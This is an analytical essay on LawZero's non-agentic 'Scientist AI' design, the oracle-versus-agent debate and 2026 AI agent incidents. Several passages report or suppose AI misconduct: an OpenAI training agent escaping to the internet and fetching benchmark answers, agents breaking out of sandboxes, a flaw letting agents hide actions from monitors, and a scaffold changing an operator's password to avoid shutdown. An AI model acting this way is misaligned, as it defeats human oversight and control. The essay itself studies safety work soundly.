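This step still lacks a finished algorithm, and writing one looks hard. For example, a newspaper might report that a minister denied that a colleague had called a drug safe, so a single claim can involve three speakers. The border between facts and claims is also unclear. Bengio and colleagues write "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a fact, and LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* does the same with "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer". Both are conclusions that scientists inferred from many observations, not single measurements, program outputs or proofs. Someone therefore has to decide which scientific conclusions can skip the weighing in step 3.

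Bengio and colleagues reply that the contextualiser should treat most sources as making claims, and that the system should answer less confidently, or not at all, where it may have misread the data. This leaves few certified facts in fields such as history and politics. They try to compensate by requiring step 2 for every claim, so that the Predictor is trained to judge truth even where it has seen hardly any facts.

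### What the Predictor estimates

The Predictor's target is a Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that remain after Bayes' rule has taken account of all the data. For a statement *y* and any assumptions *x* that the user adds, the target is

*P*ₙ(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*ₙ)

*D*ₙ is the fixed set of *n* contextualised records, and *P*₀ is the prior, the probabilities before anyone looks at the records. Bengio and colleagues want a broad prior, such as one that favours causal explanations with short descriptions. No computer could calculate *P*ₙ exactly, so a neural network, *Q*, learns to approximate it.

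In LawZero's example, the Predictor receives the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and returns a probability of 0.05. A language model also calculates probabilities, but for the next piece of text. It might give "snow" a high probability because people often write about snow in Montreal, whatever the weather will be.

Training reduces a loss, *J*(*Q*), which must equal zero only when the Predictor agrees with *P*ₙ on every query. Bengio and colleagues call such a Predictor honest because its answers depend on the prior and the data, not on their effects. An honest Predictor can still be wrong if its data are misleading or it has too little computing power.

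They also argue that contextualisation doesn't throw away anything a language model could learn. Asking how likely a given text is to continue with a given word turns next-word prediction into a question about truth. With the same data and computing power, the Predictor should therefore be able to match a language model in principle, though they haven't tested whether it does.

Training starts from random weights rather than from an existing language model. Fornasiere and colleagues reason that a random network has no coherent goals, because pursuing a goal in a complicated world takes many coordinated choices. The predictor that training aims to produce has no goals either. Consequence-invariant training is meant to keep the network from acquiring goals in between.

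### A rule against rewarding consequences

LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and also has to predict Brazil's result. He can make his prediction accurate by saying Brazil will lose and then playing badly. If he only had to explain the results of past tournaments, playing badly now wouldn't help.

Consequence-invariant training puts the Predictor in the second position. No part of the training may reward, penalise or select a Predictor because of what its answers cause once people use them. This rule covers the loss, the weight updates and the choice of which saved version to keep. A developer who released three versions for a month and kept the one whose forecasts came true most often would break the rule, even if the weights didn't change during that month. The developer may add what happened to the data for a later training run, but only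 as ordinary observations. The rule applies only to training, so it can't stop customers from favouring forecasters that steer events.

Bengio and colleagues also state the rule mathematically. They consider two possible futures that share the same past and that the prior doesn't distinguish. Swapping these futures everywhere in the description of the world would swap a consequence-invariant Predictor's answers in the same way, so the Predictor can't favour either future.

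The paper's example is a counter that starts at 0 and moves up or down by one at each step. The chance of an upward move equals whatever the Predictor forecasts, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is therefore accurate, so a Predictor could push the counter towards +5 without losing any accuracy, by forecasting 75% whenever the counter is below +5 and 25% whenever it is above.

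The swap here exchanges up with down. Under the rule, the forecast chance of moving up at +3 must equal that of moving down at −3. Steering towards +5 needs a 75% chance of moving up at both places, but 75% at +3 implies only 25% at −3, so the rule excludes it. Steering towards 0 needs a 25% chance of moving up at +3 and 75% at −3, which the rule allows. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and add that the protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has. A bank's failure and survival aren't symmetric in this way, so it is much less clear what the rule excludes there. They also say it is difficult to test from the outside whether training has followed the rule.

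### Forecasts that change events

The design treats the release of an answer as an action whose effects the Predictor can be asked about. For a bank that might fail, the question is how likely failure would be if the system published 10%, then if it published 20%, and so on. In symbols, a self-consistent forecast *q* satisfies

*q* = *Q*(*y* | *x*, do(release *q*))

The "do" marks something the system brings about rather than observes. The difference matters because a forecaster who saw a gloomy forecast in the newspaper might reasonably infer that the bank was already in trouble, but publishing such a forecast can't change the bank's past.

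The scaffold looks for a self-consistent forecast. If there are several, it chooses between them by a written rule that people can inspect. Fornasiere and colleagues suggested in March 2026 that the choice should ignore consequences, for example by picking the least committal forecast about the future. By July, Bengio and colleagues also allowed the scaffold to prefer whichever consistent forecast the Predictor predicts would do the least harm. Under that preference, the newspaper would print 10% in the example where 10%, 60% and 90% were all self-consistent. If no forecast is consistent, the scaffold can release the one that comes closest.

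The second version gives up some neutrality for a much better result, and lets an auditor see the decision. Both versions need good answers to questions about forecasts that nobody has published. Fornasiere and colleagues call getting those answers an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest building small artificial situations in which forecasts affect events and adding the results to the training data. However, how readers behave in a toy setting may be a poor guide to how they behave in a bank run.

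Before the scaffold releases an answer, a guardrail checks it for harm. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would. It then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to an event the designers have marked as harmful, so the scaffold returns "noprediction" instead.

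The guardrail measures how much releasing the answer, rather than staying silent, would raise the log-odds of harm. The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). If the chance of harm were 2% without the answer (an invented figure) and 30% with it, the log-odds would rise from −3.89 to −0.85. That is an increase of 3.04, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would block the answer.

### The safety bound

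Training will stop before the Predictor matches its target exactly, and its remaining errors might be dangerous ones. Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on how likely this is. The designers choose a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight, and decide how much increase in its log-odds they will accept. A Predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds by more than that, compared with a system that never answers. At every step of training,

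probability that the Predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Both factors refer to bands of Predictors with roughly the same loss:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random.
- C_bad is the most that training can multiply the dangerous share within any band.

Within each band, training multiplies the dangerous share by at most C_bad, and that share was at most R_shell before training. The overall probability is an average over the bands, weighted by how likely training is to end up in each, so it can't exceed the largest share in any band, which is at most C_bad × R_shell.

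The bound would be informative if, for example, at most one Predictor in a billion were dangerous in any band and training multiplied this share by at most 1,000. The chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would then be at most one in a million.

Suppose at most one in 1,000 predictors is dangerous before training, and training multiplies that share by up to 5,000. The upper bound on the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is then 5, which is uninformative because no probability is greater than 1.

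The theorem doesn't show which example is closer to reality. Suppose only one in a billion Predictors in some band were dangerous at the start, but half of those that training produced there were dangerous. C_bad would then have to be at least 500 million. The theorem would still be true, but the bound would be at least 50%.

### Why danger should need many errors

Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be tiny because they consider only harms that a single ordinary mistake is unlikely to cause. To help a system escape oversight, for example, a Predictor would have to rate many dangerous steps as safe, and those errors would all have to serve the same plan. A Predictor with random errors would overestimate the danger of some steps and underestimate the danger of others, so the guardrail would stop the plan.

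The paper's example is a mental health chatbot with the Predictor as its guardrail. Severe harm to 100 healthy users might require 100 wrong approvals for each user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of Predictors in a band would make any given one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The 1% is only an illustration, and the paper's theorem doesn't assume independence.

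That number is so small almost entirely because it assumes the errors are independent. A neural network doesn't decide separately how to judge each of 10,000 conversations, so if it has learned to underrate slow emotional pressure, that one fault could produce all 10,000 errors. Suppose one Predictor in a million has the fault (this number is also invented). R_shell is then at least one in a million, which is small but far larger than 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, and C_bad would need to stay well below a million for the bound to be reassuring.

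Bengio and colleagues partly recognise this in the appendix to the July 2026 design, which gives a more detailed bound. In that bound, the danger shrinks exponentially as the number of independent ways a Predictor can err increases. They warn that this advantage can collapse if harmful errors line up with changes to the network that hardly affect its loss. An error that training barely penalises could then be common among otherwise accurate Predictors.

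### Whether training favours dangerous Predictors

C_bad is harder to estimate than R_shell because it depends on how training affects networks that nobody has built yet. Bengio and colleagues argue that C_bad should be small because consequence-invariant training never rewards a Predictor for causing harm. Training could therefore concentrate on dangerous Predictors only if they happened to share some feature that it does reward.

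This rules out the most obvious way to get a dangerous Predictor, but there could still be a strong accidental link between predicting well and being dangerous. For instance, networks that plan ahead might be especially good at explaining data about people, who also plan ahead. Training would then favour planners without rewarding any prediction for its consequences. Whether planners are more dangerous is an open question.

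Bengio and colleagues say neither factor can be computed directly in practice. They propose training many Predictors from different random starts, then searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, while finding none would be weaker evidence in its favor, since a search can miss rare cases. They also suggest checking whether quantities visible during training, such as the size of the weight changes, predict which networks will make a chosen type of harmful error. If they do, C_bad might be large.

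The same paper has a simpler result for anyone who doubts that C_bad is small, because it doesn't depend on C_bad. As the Predictor gets closer to *P*ₙ, the risk from the whole system approaches the risk from using *P*ₙ itself behind the guardrail. This gives little assurance about a Predictor whose training stopped early.

### Inner optimisers

An inner optimiser is a goal-pursuing process that arises inside a model during training without anyone specifying it. It might answer accurately throughout training, because training changes inaccurate networks, and then skew its harm estimates once people rely on them. Removing rewards for the consequences of answers doesn't obviously prevent this, since training would still select the process for its accuracy.

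Bengio and colleagues reply that their bound holds wherever the errors come from. An inner optimiser would have to produce the same coordinated pattern of false safety judgments as any other dangerous Predictor, and would be just as rare within its band. The Predictor also keeps no memory between queries, so it can't carry a plan from one to the next. They require training to give questions about harm a minimum weight, so that false answers to them raise the loss.

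The lack of memory helps less than it might seem, because the same network answers every query and can follow one policy without notes. The scaffold may also give it a history of earlier queries as context. The minimum weight on harm questions is more useful, but an inner optimiser might give false answers only in rare situations, such as conversations that mention events after its training ended, and this would barely change its average loss. The reply therefore depends on the earlier claim about R_shell, that such Predictors are rare among accurate ones.

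### Knowledge that never reaches the answer

A network may contain information that its answers leave out. In 2021, Paul Christiano and colleagues named the task of extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge". Suppose a network has detected signs, scattered across thousands of laboratory reports, that a compound damages the liver. When a chemist asks about liver damage, the network might give the probability that an expert who had read the reports would give, rather than its own estimate. Most training records would fit either way of answering, because experts are usually right.

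Bengio and colleagues give two replies. First, the truth about the liver explains more of the data than expert opinion does. It accounts for blood tests as well as published papers, and for statements in many languages and fields, so training should favour the reading in which "the compound damages the liver" means that it does. Second, the Explainer has to put its reasons into ordinary statements, and the Predictor then assigns each one a probability. If a chain of reasons looked plausible at every step but didn't support its conclusion, these probabilities would be inconsistent, and training penalises inconsistency.

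The first reply is convincing for chemistry, where instruments supply a lot of independent evidence. It is weaker for questions about intentions or manipulation, where nearly all the evidence is what people said. A guardrail often has to answer these questions, such as whether a message unfairly pressures a vulnerable user. Bengio and colleagues accept that the problem isn't fully solved, because a network might contain knowledge in a form that no sentence expresses. They argue that the bound still applies, since hidden knowledge causes harm only if it leads to coordinated false answers.

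Researchers could test some of this by asking a Predictor whether a claim is true and whether a particular group would say it is, then checking that the answers differ where the group is known to be wrong. They could also reword or translate the questions and look for answers that change when they shouldn't.

### Whether "non-agentic" is more than a label

Raymond D raises a different objection, that "non-agentic" may describe only how people label a system's outputs. One program prints "Plan B has a 90% chance of success" and another prints "Do plan B". Both programs might have run the same search for the best plan, and most readers would respond to both messages the same way. On this view, calling the first output a prediction does not make the program safer.

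In the example of the counter that moves up and down, a Predictor that steers the counter towards +5 gives different forecasts from one that treats both directions alike, even though both only print probabilities and both are always right. The difference LawZero cares about therefore affects behaviour, and someone who knew the symmetry could detect it. But nobody has a reliable test for it outside such simple cases, so people who use a Predictor would have to largely trust whoever trained it to have made it neutral, or inspect the training themselves.

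The objection is stronger against a whole system than against the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues accept that a scaffold can combine an honest Predictor with other parts to make an agent, which falls under P4.

### What the authors leave open

The safety argument covers only hidden goals in a single Predictor. Bengio and colleagues list a good deal that they don't claim to have established:

- that people won't deliberately misuse an honest Predictor, or get round its guardrail with adversarial questions;
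- that honest mistakes, due to too little data or computing power, will be harmless;
- that the data contain enough information for *P*ₙ to recognise the dangers that matter;
- that nobody has manipulated the prior or the data to steer the answers;
- that designers have chosen the right harmful events;
- that several Predictors will remain safe when they interact;
- that agents built on the Predictor will be safe;
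- that R_shell is small for any specific harm.

The third item affects what the bound means, because the bound uses *P*ₙ to judge how likely harm is. If nothing in the data suggests that a new material is toxic, a Predictor that recommends it doesn't count as dangerous, even if the material poisons many people. This is a reasonable way to separate harm caused by hidden goals from harm caused by ignorance, but users will care about both.

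The guardrail also judges answers one at a time, so a series of acceptable answers could add up to an unacceptable risk. Suppose each of 100 answers raises the log-odds of harm by 0.05, far below a threshold of 1, and the increases add. The total increase is 5, which multiplies the odds by about 148 and turns a chance of one in 10,000 into about 1.5%. Bengio and colleagues say designers would have to check or assume that the whole series is safe, and suggest giving the system a total risk budget to divide among its answers. *AI Safety* also proposes independent verification and operational controls around the Predictor, so that its estimate isn't the only protection.

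### What LawZero had built and tested by late 2026

LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic donors, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* A year later it had about 40 staff and hoped to reach 100 within another year, Patriquin (2026) reports in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. Its immediate aim was to build a guardrail that could be attached to other companies' models. Catherine Saine, a vice-president at LawZero, told Patriquin that "maybe at the end" it would have a completely new model to rival ChatGPT or Claude.

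LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presented the July paper as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and said the team was proposing experiments to test those assumptions. The papers featured on LawZero's research page in late November included only one set of experimental results, from existing language models. None of the papers compared a trained Predictor with an ordinary model, so they provided no evidence on whether the Predictor would be more accurate, better calibrated or less inclined to flatter users. LawZero may have had unpublished results, since Fornasiere and colleagues wrote in March that it was evaluating each component as the work went on.

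The published experiments tested whether models can detect interference with their own internal activity. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues used Llama, Olmo and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. While a model processed one chosen sentence, they either switched off some of its internal signals (dropout) or added random noise. They then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. All the models easily identified it, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from examples to distinguish dropout from noise. Qwen3-32B could do this to some extent without examples, and did so more accurately when the disturbance was stronger.

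These results matter for P3 because developers have used dropout during training. A model that can detect dropout might be able to tell that it is being trained, whatever text it is reading. If it also had hidden aims, it could behave well during training and differently afterwards, which is how an inner optimiser might avoid correction. The experiments don't show that any of the models had such aims or used the signal this way.

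Part of LawZero's safety argument wouldn't apply to its near-term product, a guardrail, if it were built from an existing language model. Building it this way would be much cheaper than training a Predictor from random weights, and Bengio and colleagues say that experiments of this kind could provide evidence about the approach. But the safety argument holds that dangerous Predictors are rare at the start because random networks have no coherent goals, whereas an existing language model starts with whatever it has already learned from imitating people.

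A small experiment could avoid this problem. Researchers could train two networks of the same size from random weights, one on ordinary text and the other on a contextualised version of it. They could plant a false claim in thousands of documents, along with a few measurements that contradict it, and compare the probability each network assigns to the claim. They could also let each network's forecasts influence a simple simulated world, like the one with the counter, and measure whether either network's forecasts push it in a particular direction. A good result for the contextualised network would show that the method can work at small scale, but not that C_bad stays small in a network with enough knowledge to be broadly useful.

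## What happens when answers are turned into actions

Even if developers train a predictor with no goals of its own, people will want to act on its predictions. According to P4, the system stays restricted to answering as people use it and as it becomes more capable. Use tests this claim before growth in ability does, because people can start turning answers into actions on the day they get the system.

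Karnofsky himself showed how short the step from answers to actions is. In May 2011 he was debating AI risk with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who put the chance of everyone dying in an AI disaster at 10% or more. In their published calls and emails (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), Karnofsky sketched the kind of AI he compared to Google Maps as a short program and asked Tallinn which part worried him.

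### One line of code

With simpler names, the program looks like this:

```
1  score = understand(request)
2  for each action in possible_actions:
3      outcome = predict(action, data)
4      value = score(outcome)
5      if value is the highest so far, best = action
6  report(best)
```

- Line 1 turns the user's request into a way of scoring outcomes. For the chemist, a compound that works might score 1 and one that fails might score 0. Karnofsky thought this line only had to understand a request as well as a person would.
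- Line 2 goes through a fixed list of actions, such as testing each of the ten compounds.
- Line 3 predicts what would happen if somebody took the action, using a fixed set of data too large for any person to digest. Karnofsky thought this was the only line that had to do something beyond the abilities of existing people and computers.
- Lines 4 and 5 score each predicted outcome and keep the best action so far.
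- Line 6 shows the user that action, broken into parts, with predictions for different times and conditions.

If a programmer replaces `report(best)` with `do(best)`, the program orders the test itself. It now chooses an action for its expected outcome and carries it out, which makes it an agent. Line 1 already contained a goal, so the programmer didn't have to add one.

The new agent's danger depends mostly on the list in line 2. With ten compounds on the list, it can order ten tests, whereas Karnofsky's own version went through all possible actions. The agent also acts only once, because its data are fixed. To make it keep steering events, the programmer has to add a few lines that run the original six in a loop and update the data after each action.

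Tallinn replied that the prediction function worried him, and asked whether it would be "rather trivial" to add a main loop, or "master function", that used the predictor to maximise some explicit goal. Karnofsky answered, "Probably though not definitely." He doubted how much such a loop could achieve if it could only send packets of data, since a well-funded, able-bodied person can do much more. Tallinn had already given a frightening example, in which a master program uses the same predictor that helps the chemist, repeatedly querying it to find which packets to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere.

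Karnofsky was more worried about a person using the tool to take over the world. He thought the tool would be safe with a well-meaning user who let other people impose checks. He wrote that Google Maps doesn't drive a car unless somebody connects the two, and that doing so is "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Companies did find it tempting, and they now run driverless taxis. Tallinn also expected competing groups to cut the time their systems spent waiting for people, which is the economic pressure that Gwern describes. Karnofsky agreed that this pressure existed but didn't think it mattered much, because he expected the first reckless owner of such a system to win before any competition developed.

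### Where the goal sits

Suppose a hospital asks an AI how to shorten the wait for scans. A person can follow the AI's plan, a software scaffold can carry out its replies, or the answer can itself be a program that acts.

A hospital manager might ask an AI for a plan, read it and carry it out. The question includes some of the manager's goal, but most of it is unstated. If the plan includes dropping every patient who misses an appointment, the manager can refuse that step even if they never told the AI it would be unacceptable. Outsiders can't see the unstated part of the goal, but the hospital's board, its staff and the law already limit what managers do. This arrangement fails mainly when the manager can't tell what a step would lead to.

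The hospital could instead use a scaffold, which is code that sends the model the current bookings with an instruction to shorten the waiting list, asks what to do next, carries out the reply in the booking system and includes the result in the next query. The goal is now a sentence in the code, and anyone with access can read it, along with the list of systems the code may change. But the sentence leaves out nearly everything the manager knows, and deleting half the names would also shorten the list. An auditor can check the instruction in a minute but might have to read thousands of bookings to check what the scaffold did with it.

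If the hospital asks for a scheduling program, engineers can test it on last year's bookings before it affects a patient. The model has no further part in the work, and the goal is now inside the program, perhaps as a short formula for the average wait that an engineer can read. If the answer is instead a trained neural network with a billion internal numbers, reading it reveals very little, and the hospital faces the problem in P3 again with a system it didn't train. The program might also call the original model while it runs, in which case the hospital has a scaffold that the model wrote.

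### Whether following advice makes the adviser an agent

Some critics claim that an oracle is harmless only while people ignore it, and that once people follow its advice, it is as much an agent as any other system. On this view, a chemist who always tests the top-rated compound is just the means by which the system acts.

Defenders of oracles reply that this overlooks what makes agents dangerous. A dangerous agent chooses outputs that will bring about an outcome even if people try to prevent it, so its outputs must depend on what people will do. An oracle chooses its answers by a criterion such as truth, and the truth about a compound stays the same however the chemist responds.

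Suppose the data give compound 7 a 60% chance of working and compound 3 a 40% chance. The chemist announces that the laboratory will test whichever compound gets the lower number. A system whose goal is to have compound 7 tested would swap the two numbers. An honest predictor would still report 60% and 40%, and the laboratory would test compound 3.

The critics' claim is therefore too strong, because two systems whose users follow their answers equally closely can still behave differently once the users stop. The example also suggests an experiment in which researchers could tell a system different things about how they will use its answer, and check whether the answer changes when it shouldn't. This works only for questions whose correct answer doesn't depend on what the system says, which excludes forecasts of bank runs because a forecast can affect whether the run happens.

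Plans are a harder case because they do vary with people's responses. A good plan for shortening waits has to allow for what the staff will do, including any resistance. But a predictor would help the staff plan their resistance just as readily, which suggests that it has no stake in the result. Among people who accept this defence, some consider a written plan much less worrying than a system in a loop, while others think it is only probably safer.

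An honest predictor with no goals can become part of a system that pursues one. Suppose a scaffold, which is code that repeatedly queries the predictor and acts on its answers, is set up to keep a website running. An operator starts to shut the site down, and the scaffold includes this news in its next query about how to keep the site running. The predictor truthfully answers that changing the operator's password would do it, and the scaffold changes the password. The predictor didn't choose its answer to resist anybody, but the whole system resists being switched off because the scaffold keeps querying for ways to keep the site running and acting on the answers.

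### A dangerous plan from a source that wants nothing

The 2022 essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* argues that the danger comes from very good answers, whatever produces them. In its story, a text predictor has no wants, no memory and no ability to think for longer than about ten human seconds at a time. A user asks it for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short script that prompts the model for a list of ideas, then for code to carry out each one, and runs the code.

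The user reads the script, understands it and decides not to run it. The essay then describes what could have happened if the user had run it. The script might have crashed or placed a lot of unwanted orders. Or one copy of the model might have detected that the copies were badly coordinated and written a better parent program. In the worst case, the copies spread across a computing cluster, and the best-organised group shuts the others down. The resulting system pursues paperclips without limit, although the model inside it is no smarter than the one that suggested a shop.

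The model in the story proposes an agent because an agent is an effective way to get paperclips, and it need not want the agent to exist. Forbidding the model to call itself doesn't help, because it then suggests calling a different model. If the user asks only for advice on running a factory, the model helps invent self-replicating machines that could kill everyone if somebody sent them the wrong instructions.

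This is a story, not an experiment, and its later steps need a great deal to go right. The first step no longer seems far-fetched, since coding agents now routinely hand parts of a job to copies of themselves. A commenter on *optimality is the tiger and agents are its teeth* complained that it presents an intuition as an argument, and called it clearly false that agency is independent of the power to optimise. If the commenter is right, a model that can write such good plans may have goals after all. That would be a problem for P2, but it wouldn't make the plans any safer.

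### A plan that needs vast computing power

We can test the essay's claim on a request whose best answer needs a lot of computing power. Suppose a laboratory asks a predictor how to screen as many compounds as possible by computer before Friday. The predictor evaluates three plans (the numbers are invented for this example).

| Plan | Compounds screened by Friday | Chance of screening at least 20 million |
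|---|---|---|
| Use the laboratory's own servers | 2 million | 0% |
| Rent servers within the budget | 30 million | 97% |
| Break into other people's computers | 500 million | 99.9% |

If the program ranks plans by the predicted number of compounds, a plan to break into computers will rank well above the others, because extra computers would help. The predictor forecasts this correctly without having any use for the computing power itself. The essay is therefore right that a plan can contain instrumental subgoals even if the system that wrote it has none.

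A bounded goal is not enough to prevent the break-in. If the laboratory needs only 20 million compounds, the other 480 million are worthless. But a program that picks the plan most likely to reach 20 million will still choose the break-in, because it raises the chance of success by 2.9 percentage points. The laboratory has to treat any plan with, say, at least a 95% chance of success as good enough, and then choose among those plans on other grounds, such as the harm they would do.

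An agent with this goal might hide the break-in from anyone likely to object, whereas an honest predictor describes it when asked. If the laboratory rejects the plan, the predictor goes on to evaluate plans that use only rented servers. The essay similarly acknowledges that, in its own ending, refusing to run the script would have been harder if an intelligent agent had been trying to get it run. But refusal works only if people recognise what the plan would do. They would notice a plan labelled "break into other people's computers", but might easily miss the same instruction in a 3,000-line program that sends work to every machine it can reach.

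### Goals in readable code

LawZero deliberately chooses where to put a system's goals. Bengio and colleagues put any agency the system needs into scaffold code that auditors can read, and keep it out of the Predictor. The scaffold may consider consequences only through written criteria. The guardrail checks actions as well as answers, so in the laboratory's case it should block the break-in and let the scaffold rent servers.

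This is an improvement over a trained agent, whose goals nobody can look up. An auditor who finds "as many compounds as possible" in the code can change it to "20 million, with at least a 95% chance". But readable code doesn't make behaviour predictable. The paperclip script's user understood every one of its few lines, but what the script would have done depended on code that the model hadn't written yet.

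Even a guardrail with a low error rate can fail often when a scaffold always takes the highest-scoring plan. Suppose a scaffold considers 10,000 plans, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the guardrail misses one harmful plan in 500. Two harmful plans get through. If harmful plans tend to score higher because they use resources that harmless plans don't, the scaffold will probably pick one of those two. If all 9,000 harmless plans also pass and are good enough, choosing at random among the 9,002 would reduce the risk of picking a harmful one to about one in 4,500.

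The safety bound doesn't cover this case, because here two ordinary mistakes are enough to cause harm. It also doesn't cover deliberate misuse. Someone who obtained the Predictor could write a scaffold with no guardrail, which is essentially what Tallinn described in 2011.

### From answering to acting, 2020 to 2026

When OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, it could only continue a text. ChatGPT made such models easy to question from late 2022, but people still had to act on the answers themselves. In spring 2023, a free program called Auto-GPT ran a model in a loop, prompting it for the next step towards a goal and then carrying out that step. This loop was Tallinn's master function, although it often got stuck. In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer by moving the cursor, clicking and typing.

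In these early loops, the decision to act was largely written in code that people could read. Developers then began training models to make that decision themselves. In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) introduced o3 and o4-mini, which could search the web, run Python code and make images while working on a question. OpenAI had trained them to reason about when and how to use these tools, and called this a step towards a ChatGPT that carries out tasks independently. A scaffold can still block a tool, but an auditor can no longer read the scaffold to find out why a model used one.

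People still intervened often in the work of AI agents in 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports on OpenAI's measurements of its own agents from January to July. Success rates generally rose, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The agents seldom did high-level planning. People therefore kept a good deal of control over the purpose of the work, even though they had given up control over most individual steps.

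### OpenAI's pause on tool use

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got onto the live internet while trying to answer a question, according to OpenAI's account in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. The agent had to identify a person from biographical details and clues in a blog post, using only a stored copy of the web. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, it wrote code to query other search engines, but the requests failed. It then inferred that the question might come from BrowseComp, a public test of search skill, and downloaded the test's questions from the stored copy to look for the answer. It also reached a public chatbot through a gap in the network filtering.

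The task required only a name, so an answer-only rule applied to the final output would have allowed all of this. OpenAI said its reward signal had correctly penalised the behaviour, but it still decided not to resume training that model.

OpenAI stopped the training run and then paused all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. This suggests that people could still use the models without tools, and that OpenAI considered answers alone safer. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and "internal inference" on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The word "internal" suggests that the pause applied to the company's own use of the models, and neither quoted statement mentions customers losing access to ChatGPT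 or its tools.

The episode gives P4 limited support. It shows that a developer can take tools away from its best models, at least briefly and after a visible failure. But OpenAI used the pause to make it safer for its models to act, and didn't permanently limit them to answering questions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company restarted training with internet access blocked, after teams of its own agents had tried to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws.

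In a separate pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found a flaw in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting the safeguards it relied on in production, but The Straits Times reports that the two groups hadn't verified the fixes. Until someone does, outsiders have to take OpenAI's word that its records of its agents' actions are complete.

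## Whether a system safe enough to trust must be broadly useful

Most of the dispute about oracles concerns whether developers can make a useful system safe. Another claim is that any AI safe enough to trust must also be broadly useful. If this is true, developers who build a safe system will also have built a useful one. But they can't start with a more limited system in the hope that it will be easier to make safe, because no such system would be safe enough to trust.

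If "safe" only means harmless, a safe system need not be broadly useful, since a switched-off computer is harmless and useless. "Safe enough to trust" has to mean something stronger. It could mean that people can rely on any answer the system gives, that the system's goals match human values, or that the system can identify which answers would do harm. Each meaning leads to a different argument about whether the system must be broadly useful.

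### Relying on every answer

The argument from reliability has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People can rely on the system's answers to any question.
2. A reliable answer helps the person who needed it.
3. People can put most intellectual work into the form of questions.
4. The system therefore helps with most intellectual work.

The argument depends on the words "any question", which build in the assumption that the system has something reliable to tell a doctor, a lawyer and a bridge engineer. If the chemist can rely on a system only for questions about lung compounds, the argument shows only that it is useful for those questions.

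An answer can also be reliable but unhelpful. In an invented example, one of the chemist's ten compounds will probably work, but nobody knows which. One system gives every compound a 10% chance. Another gives one compound a 55% chance and the other nine 5% each. Both can be perfectly calibrated, meaning that compounds with a given forecast succeed at the forecast rate. But a chemist choosing one compound to test would succeed 55% of the time with the second system and only 10% of the time with the first.

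We can repair the argument by requiring answers that are both informative and reliable on every subject. The conclusion then follows only because the premise already assumes that the system is broadly useful, so the argument gives developers no reason to expect that making a system safer will make it more useful.

### Matching human values

*Oracle AI* describes the problem of building a safe oracle as "FAI-complete". FAI stands for Friendly AI, an AI whose goals benefit humanity. The word "complete" comes from computer science, where a problem is complete for a class if a solution to it would also solve every other problem in the class. The entry's argument, which draws on a taxonomy by Luke Muehlhauser, goes roughly like this:

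1. A truly intelligent oracle has goals.
2. Its answers could change the world a great deal, however narrow the channel.
3. A system with that much influence is safe only if its goals are fully compatible with human goals.
4. Its designers therefore need a full specification of human values.
5. Anyone with such a specification could build a Friendly AI directly and skip the oracle.

LawZero rejects the premise that an intelligent system must have goals. Someone who accepts that premise can still doubt that safety requires full compatibility with human values, which is the step the argument depends on most. A chess engine has a goal and no information about human values, but it harms nobody because its goal is bounded.

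The argument is more convincing for some questions than for others. If a government asks how it should respond to an epidemic, the system needs some standard for weighing deaths against lost schooling to answer well. If the government asks how many people will die under each of four policies, officials can do the weighing themselves. *Oracle AI* makes a similar distinction. It classes an "advisor" that works out what people ought to do as FAI-complete, meaning as hard as building a friendly AI, and treats a predictor as a separate case with its own dangers.

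Even if every premise is true, it follows only that the designers would know how to build something broadly useful. The oracle they had already built might still answer only questions about chess.

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky made the more modest point that oracles and agents need much the same safety research. For example, both need a predictive model of the world, and designers have to make the system pick out the user within that model. "The insides would look a lot more similar than the outsides", he wrote. He compared Karnofsky's view to thinking that someone who improves sales for an orange company couldn't do the same for a banana company. He granted that an oracle that never modified itself would spare researchers some problems, but thought this removed only one part of the work. He also admitted he hadn't got far in stating precisely what people gain by approving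 an AI's suggestions.

LawZero's program partly supports his view, since building a safe agent also requires teaching a system what counts as harm. Consequence-invariant training is an exception because it doesn't help an agent that has to learn from the results of its actions. Shared research also makes a good agent easier to build once a safe oracle exists, but it doesn't make the oracle more useful.

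### Knowing enough to recognise harm

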